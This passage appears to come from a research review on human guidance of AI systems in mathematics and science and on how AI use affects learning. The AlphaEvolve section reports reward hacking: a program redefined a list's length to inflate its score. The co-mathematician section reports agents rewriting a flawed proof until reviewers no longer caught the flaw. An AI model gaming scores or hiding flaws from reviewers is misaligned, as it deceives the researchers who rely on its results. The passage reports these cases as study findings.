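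With the advisor, Albilich found the proof in 6.8 hours of computing. Gong and colleagues stopped the run without the advisor after 10.4 hours, when it had used almost twice as many tokens and still not solved the problem. That run had verified more intermediate statements, 18 compared with 10, and combined some of them into 16 complete arguments for smaller claims. None of these settled the original question, which the run with the advisor settled with a single line of argument.

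Each condition had only one run, so luck could explain the difference, and the run without the advisor might have succeeded later. On another problem from the same collection, Albilich found the same answer with and without the advisor. The run without the advisor took about half an hour longer, used slightly fewer tokens, and relied on an exhaustive computer check, while the run with the advisor produced a more theoretical argument.

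If the result on problem 21.142 holds up, it changes how to interpret the execution–strategy gap. The advisor runs on the same model as the agents it directs, so the model could choose a better strategy once it had a separate role for doing so. Wang's work on AdaBoost suggests something similar, because the useful change of direction came from a model reading the failed attempts in a fresh conversation. People still designed the advisor's role and decided when it should step in, but they did so before the system was given the problem and without knowing how to solve it.

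Shu and colleagues tested a different form of advice from a model. Sol wrote a study guide based on its attempts at earlier tasks, and Terra read it before trying 48 practical verification tasks, including proofs in Lean. Terra solved 51% of them on average, compared with 36% when its guide was written without access to earlier attempts and 43% when the guide was based on Terra's own attempts. On two outside benchmarks the gains were five points or less, and Sol did slightly worse on one of them with its own guide. One model's notes on its earlier attempts can therefore help another model, though the benefit seems to depend on how similar the new tasks are.

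### Faster searches and better results

A good hint might only save time, without changing the result the model eventually reaches. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving programs, was used on 67 mathematical problems. Balko and colleagues summarize that work and write that expert hints made the agent more efficient but did not clearly raise the best performance it could reach.

The 67 problems come from Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They explain that the user's advice influences how the language model rewrites promising programs. Their ablations, tests that change one component and keep the rest fixed, varied the amount of parallel computing and the choice of language model, but not the advice. The statement about hints is therefore a second-hand summary of experience, not a measured effect.

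The ablations show why speed and final quality should be considered separately. With more parallel processes, AlphaEvolve found good results sooner but used more computing in total. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, yet many cheap runs could beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so the better model made better results possible there.

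Hints may also work in both ways. Merlin-Bench can't distinguish between them because Terra had only ten minutes for each task. Terra passed 13 more tasks with the Expert prompt than without advice, but it might have solved some of them by itself in an hour. For a researcher who can leave an agent running overnight, a hint that saves 50 minutes matters much less than one that leads to a result the agent would never have found.

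Georgiev and colleagues also noticed that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They suggest that the cheap model's ideas are worse on average but add variety. A strategy hint usually reduces variety because it concentrates the attempts on one approach. This helps when the approach is right, but it may prevent the system from finding a better one.

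### How well the usual advice holds up

Several mathematicians have published advice on working with these models. Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, writes for students and other beginners, while Zimmer and colleagues write for researchers who let agents work alone for hours. Both recommend describing the problem precisely. The heritability calculation supports this advice and also shows that stating the right assumption may not be enough. If the literature usually makes a different assumption, the prompt may have to exclude it explicitly. Similarly, Zimmer and colleagues report from experience that agents regularly violate unwritten expectations.

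Etingof also advises researchers to share their own ideas with the model. The tests support this when the ideas are specific. Two named papers or an outline of a proof helped, while four keywords or a general description of the method did not lead to more successful proofs. He suggests listing the ideas in the prompt and asking the model which are most promising. This may be safer than telling the model to follow one of them, because the model can reject a bad idea, but none of these studies compared the two approaches.

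The closest thing to a test of Zimmer and colleagues' ten standing rules is the Engineer prompt, which also tells the model to keep records and check its work before moving on. With this prompt, the model had five more successes out of 40. Zimmer and colleagues don't report removing the rules one at a time, so it is unclear which ones matter. One of their rules for mathematics is to look for counterexamples before attempting a proof. They say this either prevents a wasted attempt or often reveals why the statement is true. Their claim is plausible, and easy to test by giving the same agent the same list of true and false conjectures with and without the rule.

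These tests don't cover some other common advice. Etingof suggests asking a second model to check a proof and telling it that the user is sceptical. He also recommends summarizing a long conversation and starting a new one from the summary. Albilich's advisor works a little like this, but Albilich differs from an ordinary chat in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether this helps. Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. Sun and colleagues' prompts did this both with and without hints, so their results don't show whether it helps.

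This kind of advice also ages quickly. In May 2026, Etingof wrote that models were better at imitating established arguments than at producing really original mathematics, and he predicted that his guide would soon be out of date. By August, Claude had produced its result on the zeros of the zeta function, and Maynard saw a new idea in it. Sun and colleagues tested models from before that summer and plan to update their findings. If newer models solve the copula problem without a hint but still fail on the long proof about heritability, that would suggest that choosing a strategy has become less of an obstacle than carrying it out.

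Some of Etingof's advice is meant to help beginners learn. He tells them to try a problem themselves before giving it to a model, and to ask for hints before a full solution. This may well slow them down. These tests can't show whether the delay is worth it, because they measured only what the models produced, not what the people learned.

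## Experiments with people: who gets more from a model, and who learns

If expert advice can help a model as much as it did on Merlin-Bench, people who guide well should get more from the same model than people who guide badly. Researchers have run several experiments to check this. In other experiments, they took the model away afterwards and tested what people had learned.

### Skill at working with a model

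*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed how 667 people did on reasoning problems with and without a model. Access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23, so having a model mattered more than which of the two it was. People who were weaker on their own gained the most, though the stronger ones still got the best results.

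A score achieved with a model depends on the person's own ability, the difficulty of the problem, the quality of the model and the person's skill at using it. Riedl and Weidmann separate these with item response theory, a statistical method that testing organizations use to compare candidates who answered different questions. In its simplest version, a person with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with this probability:

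chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A person's chance of solving a problem is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Each person has one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with a model, κ. Suppose Ann and Ben each solve half the problems of a certain difficulty alone. With the same model, Ann solves 88% of such problems and Ben 73%. Their θ, the model and the difficulty are the same, so under this method the difference is due to κ, which is one unit higher for Ann.

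With only a few problems per person, a gap like that could easily be luck. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports more convincing evidence that, across everyone, two abilities explain the answers better than one, by about five standard errors. So being good at problems and being good at solving them with a model are different skills, even if many people have both.

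Riedl and Weidmann also found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, predicted how well people did with a model but not how well they did alone. This is plausible, since a user has to guess which facts the model is missing. For people with a theory-of-mind score of zero, the estimated benefit of having a model was about zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a sizeable gain or loss. The finding is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign theory of mind.

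They compare against people working alone, so they don't show whether the model would have done even better without the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pools 106 experiments and finds that people with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this kind of analysis and finds that the strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was which of the two did better alone. The combination beat people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Results were also better when the two divided the work, as Alpöge and Claude seem to have done.

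### Whether expertise helps

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model improved performance on average, but some people gained far more than others. Skill at getting useful output from the model, filtering it and verifying it predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The average gain is a causal result because access to the model was random, but the link with skill is another correlation. The study is also a weak test of whether expertise matters, since people studying a subject for the first time presumably don't differ much in what they already know about it.

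*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compares users by their knowledge of the subject and by their AI literacy. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between groups, and AI literacy explained that difference. With the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time, so the one significant result is weak evidence of a real difference.

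In a more informative study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, all using the same coding agent. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same columns it then used for prediction. If "likely to leave" is defined as working more than 50 hours a week, a model given people's hours will predict it almost perfectly but reveal nothing about who leaves. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

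The eight participants with the most experience in data science produced slightly more valid work than the other twelve, but fewer of them finished. When asked afterwards about what they had built, these experts scored 51% on average and the novices 22%. Two experts noticed the circular reasoning in their own models, but no novice did. Three experts scored zero, including one who had handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. So expertise helped participants understand what they had built, but the experts still had to do some of the work themselves.

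Ma and colleagues also report a trade-off between understanding and progress. Participants who understood more had notebooks that were on average 30% complete, compared with 76% for those who understood less. The scoring may exaggerate this trade-off because it left out questions about stages that a participant hadn't reached. People who had barely started could get a high score on fewer questions, including one that the instructions had already answered. But this can't explain the two designers who handed in complete notebooks and scored zero on understanding.

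### Researchers with and without ChatGPT

Unlike these studies, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) assigned researchers to different amounts of AI involvement. It randomly sorted 288 social scientists, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, look for errors in its code and suggest further checks. Some teams had no AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people passed everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

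| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% has little bearing on what an agent could do now. The result in the second row may stay relevant for longer. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). They weren't clearly worse at finding minor errors. Perhaps they spent their time following up what ChatGPT pointed out and read less of the code themselves, though the error counts can't show this. Better models will catch more errors, but researchers who rely on them may still look less carefully for the errors they miss.

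Brodeur and colleagues didn't test how well anyone understood the papers afterwards. For that, the best experiments are on pupils and programmers.

### School mathematics with and without GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three conditions for four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

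During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor. Both tools used GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had a hidden prompt with the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
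| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base improved practice scores by 48% relative to the group without AI, and GPT Tutor improved them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the group without AI, with a margin of error from about 3% to 30%. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the group without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

GPT-4 was an early model, and it was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answers to the practice problems. GPT Base might therefore have harmed learning by teaching pupils wrong methods. To test this, the researchers compared problems on which GPT-4 made more or fewer mistakes. Its logical errors considerably lowered the practice scores of pupils using GPT Base, but had almost no effect on their scores on the matching exam questions. More likely, pupils had the model do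 the work they were meant to practise, since their most common message was "What is the answer?"

If so, better models won't solve the problem. A current model would get nearly all of these exercises right, which would raise practice scores and leave pupils with even less reason to think for themselves. They also might not notice that they were learning less. Pupils who had used GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

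AI doesn't always have this effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews randomized experiments, including one in which medical students revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet sources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without it. In another, children learning to program did far better during lessons when they had an AI code generator, but did about the same as the others on a test straight afterwards. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit. The effect probably depends on what the AI replaces, which was searching the web for the medical students and the practice itself in Turkey.

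### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people closer to researchers in age and experience. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

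The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. (Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is slightly smaller, about 15 percentage points.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one error for the typical programmer with it. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their messages to it.

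Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
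| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| No assistant | 26 | 23 min | 67% |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 33%, while the other 12 averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without the assistant. The similar averages don't prove that the assistant does no harm to people who use it actively.

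### Why the patterns don't prove it

Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, so the assistant caused the lower average score, apart from random variation. But participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or known more about similar libraries, and would then have scored higher anyway.

Two very different explanations fit the numbers. In the first, the 12 active users would have scored 69% without the assistant and the 12 passive users 65%, which averages to the observed 67%. The assistant then had no effect on the active users' scores and lowered the passive users' scores by 32 points. In the second, the active users would have scored 85% and the passive users 49%, which also averages to 67%. The assistant then lowered both groups' scores by 16 points, and active use did not reduce the loss. The truth is probably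 somewhere in between, but the experiment can't show where. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the study, the patterns do not establish a causal link.

To find out, someone has to assign people to different ways of using the same model. The experiment in Turkey comes close, because pupils were randomly assigned to use a model that refused to give answers, and it is good evidence that the tool's design matters. It is less clear which part of the design helped, since GPT Tutor both withheld the answers and had the correct solutions. GPT-4's errors made little difference on the exam, which suggests that withholding the answers mattered more.

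Another option is to assign people to training. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in an introductory programming course, in which brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Researchers can also vary how much people must give up to get AI help, as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did with logic puzzles. People who asked for help did worse on their own afterwards than their scores with help suggested, while those who never asked kept improving. That comparison has the same weakness as the six patterns, because people chose whether to ask. But the amount they had to give up was set at random, so comparing people who had to give up a lot with those who had to give up little avoids the problem.

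### How far this applies to researchers

There appear to be no randomized experiments on whether mathematicians or mathematics graduate students understand less when a model does more of the work. The study by Brodeur and colleagues included doctoral students, but they were in social science, and it tested only what their teams produced. The closest study in subject is *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), which describes an AI tutor for 148 undergraduates in a discrete mathematics course, some of whom got access earlier than others. These students were learning to write proofs of known results and could find out from the course whether they had succeeded. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) follows twelve researchers for 100 minutes, with no comparison group. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) is about doctoral researchers, but its evidence that AI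 can improve performance without improving knowledge comes largely from education.

Some of the differences suggest that researchers would lose less. The pupils were doing exercises that someone else had set, and the programmers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible. A mathematician usually wants to know why a theorem is true, has weeks to find out, and often has to understand the proof to check it. Dobriban spent days filling in details that GPT-5 Pro had skipped, which is much closer to asking for explanations than to pasting in an answer. The pupils and programmers also took their tests right after the task, so nobody knows how much of the difference would have lasted.

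There are also reasons to think that researchers may learn less when they use AI. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those without the assistant scored higher on average. Those with the assistant had to ask for each piece of help in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need much less from the user, to reduce learning further. And if Lean has already certified a proof, a mathematician can know that it is correct without understanding it.

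Doctoral students are probably the researchers most like the people in these experiments, because they are still acquiring skills that their supervisors already have. Bui-Thanh's two undergraduates spent ten weeks on cases that a model later reproduced quickly. If they had started with the model, they would have had the formula much sooner and missed most of the practice. An experiment could measure whether they would also have understood it less. Researchers could give graduate students the same lemma to prove, randomly assign them to get a full proof from a model, only hints from it, or no AI help, and a month later ask them to prove a variation on their own. If the effect were as large as among the programmers, comparing two of these groups would take about 60 students for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would take about 230, more than most mathematics departments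 could recruit.

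## Observed use, surveys and usage records

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let 11 mathematicians use AlphaEvolve for three months on research problems of their own choice, whereas the pupils and programmers in the experiments above worked on tasks that someone else had set. The participants were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. Together they set up more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each.

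### What a mathematician gives AlphaEvolve

The user starts an AlphaEvolve experiment by providing a description of the goal in ordinary language, a simple and usually poor solution in Python, and a scoring function. The scoring function rates every program that AlphaEvolve produces, and AlphaEvolve can't change it. Language models then repeatedly rewrite promising programs while the user watches the best score. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

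The kissing problem asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the balls are coins, and six fit around a seventh. The problem statement could be "fit in as many as possible", the starting program could place four coins around the central one, and the scoring function could check for overlaps and count the coins. This setup works less well in high dimensions. Experienced users had learned to have AlphaEvolve improve a program that searches for an arrangement within a time limit, instead of asking for the arrangement directly. The developers put such lessons into the prompt of a setup assistant, which drafted the problem statement, starting program and scoring function from a short description, so participants had some of DeepMind's strategic advice before they typed anything.

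Bäuerle and colleagues use the word "intentmaking" for the process of finding out what to ask. The mathematicians started with a goal, but often realized what they had failed to specify only after seeing early results. One mathematician spent little time on the first description because it seemed easier to see what the assistant produced and then correct it.

"Sensemaking" means interpreting the results. A user has to decide whether a rising score means real progress and, if so, what idea is behind it. The programs could be more than 1,000 lines long, so participants mostly looked at the score graph and pictures of the constructions. One couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Another let an experiment run longer to see whether simpler solutions would emerge. Participants used what they learned to adjust the next setup. They typically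 began with short runs, kept adjusting, and only then started runs that lasted several days.

### Partial credit for hyperplanes

Bäuerle and colleagues print part of a conversation about hyperplanes between a participant and a member of the development team. Hyperplanes are flat cuts through a space (lines in two dimensions, planes in three), and the problem appears to be finding the fewest that can cut every edge of a cube in n dimensions. An ordinary cube has 12 edges. A horizontal plane halfway up cuts the four vertical edges, and two more planes cut the other eight, so three planes are enough. Similarly, n hyperplanes are always enough in n dimensions, and the hard part is using fewer.

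AlphaEvolve easily found n hyperplanes that together cut every edge of an n-dimensional cube, or n − 1 with a hint from the mathematician, and then got stuck. The team member thought the score was too sparse. A six-dimensional cube has 192 edges, and if only complete solutions earn credit, five hyperplanes that miss one edge score no better than five that miss 100. The score then doesn't show which changes bring AlphaEvolve closer to a solution.

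The mathematician asked whether scores could be fractional, with 5.1 meaning six hyperplanes that were close to being five. The team member suggested favouring sets in which five hyperplanes do almost all of the cutting. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member then proposed a high penalty for every missed edge.

A made-up scoring rule shows why the penalty has to be high. Let the cost of an attempt be the number of hyperplanes plus a fixed penalty for each missed edge, so that lower costs are better:

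| Attempt | Cost with a penalty of 0.05 | Cost with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hyperplanes, no edges missed | 6 | 6 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 10 edges missed | 5.5 | 105 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 1 edge missed | 5.05 | 15 |
| 5 hyperplanes, no edges missed | 5 | 5 |

With the low penalty, five hyperplanes that miss ten edges score better than a complete set of six, so the search may fill up with nearly complete sets that don't lead to a solution. The high penalty ranks every complete set in the table above every incomplete one, while still improving the score when the number of missed edges falls from ten to one.

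This guidance is closer to formulating the problem than to suggesting a strategy, because it contains no idea about how to cut the cube. It still required knowledge of both the mathematics and the search. The mathematician knew that near misses could mislead, and the team member knew what AlphaEvolve needed in order to improve. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report whether the new score led to a better construction.

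### A list with a false length

A scoring function can also be too easy to satisfy. One participant found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Python allows this because a program can define its own kind of list and set the length it gives. Suppose the scoring function for the coin problem checks the coins in a list for overlaps and then uses the list's length as the score. A program could score 1,000, without changing the scoring function, by returning six properly placed coins in a list with a stated length of 1,000. Copying the coins into an ordinary list before counting them would close this loophole.

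Reward hacking happened often. One participant said that often, when AlphaEvolve seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Before each experiment, a "critique agent" looked for loopholes the developers already knew about. Participants found this helpful, but new hacks still turned up during the runs.

A competent programmer could spot the false length without knowing any geometry. In the 50 answers where Aletheia solved an unintended version of an Erdős problem, the mathematics was correct, so only someone who knew what Erdős had meant could reject them. Automated checks will probably replace human reviewers for errors like the false length sooner than for misinterpreted problems.

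### What the AlphaEvolve study can't settle

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, and its employees designed the interface, ran the study and interpreted the interviews. They conclude that treating the system as an autonomous assistant was risky and that participants succeeded by adjusting their experiments step by step. The interviews support this as a description of what participants did, but the study had no comparison group, such as mathematicians who could not change their first setup, or programmers without specialist knowledge working on the same problems. So nobody knows how much the adjustments improved the results.

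The conditions were also unusually good. Participants could ask the developers for help in a shared channel, as the hyperplane conversation shows, and they had no strict limits on computing. A university group that has to pay for each run might experiment much less.

The participants published several papers based on their findings, which is good evidence that AlphaEvolve was useful to some of them. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many problems participants tried and abandoned. They argue that the cycle of setup and interpretation turns a computer search into real mathematical understanding, but they didn't test what anyone had understood.

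### Three successes with the AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind also gave a small number of mathematicians access to its AI co-mathematician, the system whose coordinating agent divides a project into parallel strands. *AI co-mathematician* describes in detail three users who guided the system in quite different ways.

Marc Lackenby began with only the statement of problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, which asks whether every finite group has a "just finite" description by generators and relations. A description is just finite if removing any one of its relations makes the group infinite. For example, the group with two elements can be described by one generator a and the relation a² = 1. This description is just finite because, without the relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group becomes infinite. The description would not be just finite if it also included a⁴ = 1, because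 either relation alone keeps the group finite.

One strand of agents looked for counterexamples. It found a general way to construct descriptions that aren't just finite, but this didn't settle the question because the same groups may have other descriptions. The strand was ready to stop with a sharper conjecture, but during the review another agent noticed a method that might prove the answer was yes. A reviewing agent found a gap in the resulting proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. When Lackenby read it, he saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" and realized he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, and he then generalized the result.

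Here the model supplied the strategy and the human repaired a step, the opposite of what one would expect from the execution–strategy gap. Lackenby's intuition still mattered, because he saw promise in a proof the system had marked as wrong. He concluded that the system "works best when the user is familiar with the area".

Gergely Bérczi, who had also published results from AlphaEvolve, supplied much more at the start. He wanted to prove that certain sequences of coefficients are positive and log-concave, which means the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. The sequence 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 qualifies, since 4² is more than 1 × 6 and 6² is more than 4 × 4. He uploaded a note with the background, the known methods and possible directions, including one suggested by AlphaEvolve's failure on the harder cases. The system produced proofs of two of his conjectures, though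 people were still checking the proofs in detail when the paper appeared. Even with this carefully prepared prompt, much of the useful work was correcting the plan. For one conjecture, the agents found that the statement was false for n = 1 and n = 2, abandoned their first strategy and obtained another from Gemini Deep Think.

Semon Rezchikov asked for help with a technical subproblem and discussed it with the coordinating agent until they agreed on a precise statement of it. The system then found an elegant lemma that essentially answered his question. Other AI systems had failed with the same prompt, but he hadn't run them repeatedly, so this is weak evidence about which system is better. He also valued learning quickly from the system that another approach didn't work, because he thought he could otherwise have spent a week on it.

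The paper also reports that other users found the system less effective for their work, but gives no number or reasons. Its acknowledgements list more than 30 testers, some of them Google employees, so these three are a small and favourable selection. Bérczi expected the way mathematicians use such models to "make a big difference" between them. This could plausibly explain the mixed reactions, but so could differences between the problems they worked on.

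Some of the problems came from the system. An agent that couldn't repair a flawed proof sometimes kept rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer detected the flaw. In other cases the agents kept arguing, and their reasoning got worse with each round. Users learned to recognize these patterns and to trust the output less, a skill that has little to do with knowing group theory.

The research institute Epoch AI tested the same system on 48 very hard problems from the FrontierMath benchmark, with no human help beyond the question. It solved 23 of them, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had solved 19%. The extra computing and built-in reviews evidently helped, but nobody had mathematicians steer the system through the same problems, which would have been the most direct test of what a user like Lackenby adds.

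### Hours saved and ideas left untested

Outside mathematics, most of the evidence comes from surveys of scientists. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day, and about 7% used it rarely or never.

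A scientist who does 47 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week is about 17% more productive. This is close to the 15% that Pixton gave as an upper limit for his own mathematical research, so the two estimates conflict less than they might seem to. But hours saved are hard to estimate. If AI builds an interactive chart in one hour instead of eight, it saves seven hours only if the scientist would otherwise have built the chart by hand.

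An average can also hide large differences between people. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and found that the 9% of workers who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If scientists are like other workers, a typical scientist saves less than seven hours. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Codreanu and colleagues recruited participants through online panels, which may have biased their sample toward frequent users of AI.

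Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the respondents who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking what it produced. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. The survey can't show whether they check well.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to think of four hypotheses a month and test all four. If AI helps it think of eight and test five, the backlog grows by three a month, even though the laboratory is testing more than before. Researchers' judgement about which five to test would then become more valuable, at least until models can choose equally well. However, a backlog could also grow because AI suggests many bad hypotheses, and Codreanu and colleagues didn't assess the hypotheses' quality. Respondents also reported a shift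 towards safer questions, which would be a worrying way to deal with the surplus.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes climate scientists who wrote an assessment with an AI assistant and then answered a survey about it. All of them estimated that the assistant had made the work at least twice as fast, but none fully trusted it. They added most of the final report's content themselves. In the survey, 31% agreed that the assistant's first draft had anchored their thinking, and 23% disagreed. The speedup is their own estimate, since nobody wrote the same assessment without AI. Their additions are firmer evidence because anyone can compare the drafts.

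### Who supplies the ideas

Usage records don't rely on people's memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, covering seven fields including mathematics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, so the long proof searches that mathematicians write about are hardly typical of scientists' daily use.

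Who supplied the ideas depended on the stage of the work. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions. When they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. This suggests that many researchers already get some of their early ideas from a model but keep control of the question they finally pursue. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a summary of the study, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The messages can't show how many of those ideas the scientists adopted or whether the ideas were good.

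Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise, even within the same kind of task. Perhaps the model made more mistakes on those requests, or perhaps scientists cared more about the answers. Scientists may also have checked answers to the other two thirds outside ChatGPT, for example by working through a proof on paper.

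Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis took up about 28% of researchers' time but 34% of Claude sessions and 48% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Scientists in an accompanying survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to the results than data analysis.

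*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that scientists used Claude two to four times as much, relative to the time each task takes, for the fifth of tasks that AI should in theory do best. They hardly used it for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work. People evidently choose tasks that suit the model, so a high success rate in such records may reflect good choices about what to delegate as much as a good model. Those choices are a form of human guidance that does not appear in the prompts.

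### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

This problem affects the most detailed figures on unaided work, which come from inside OpenAI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
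| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for trouble while a new model learns) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated over these months, and that alone can raise the overall success rate. Suppose they delegate only these two types of task, and the agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other type. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to about 47%, although the agents haven't improved. The real agents almost certainly did improve, since OpenAI released stronger models during the year. But it isn't possible to tell from the table how much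 of the increase came from better agents and how much from people learning what to delegate.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

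It doesn't follow that the help more than doubled the number of successes. A researcher may step in to save an agent that is about to fail, or only to tell it to carry on with the plan, as Zimmer and colleagues often had to do. To measure the effect of the help, OpenAI could require researchers to leave the agent alone in a random selection of sessions, and compare these with sessions in which they may step in. The company has enough sessions to do this within weeks.

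People also kept most of the strategic work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In interviews summarized by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they had discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. These impressions, from people who work with the agents every day, suggest that people still lead in strategy but that their lead is shrinking.

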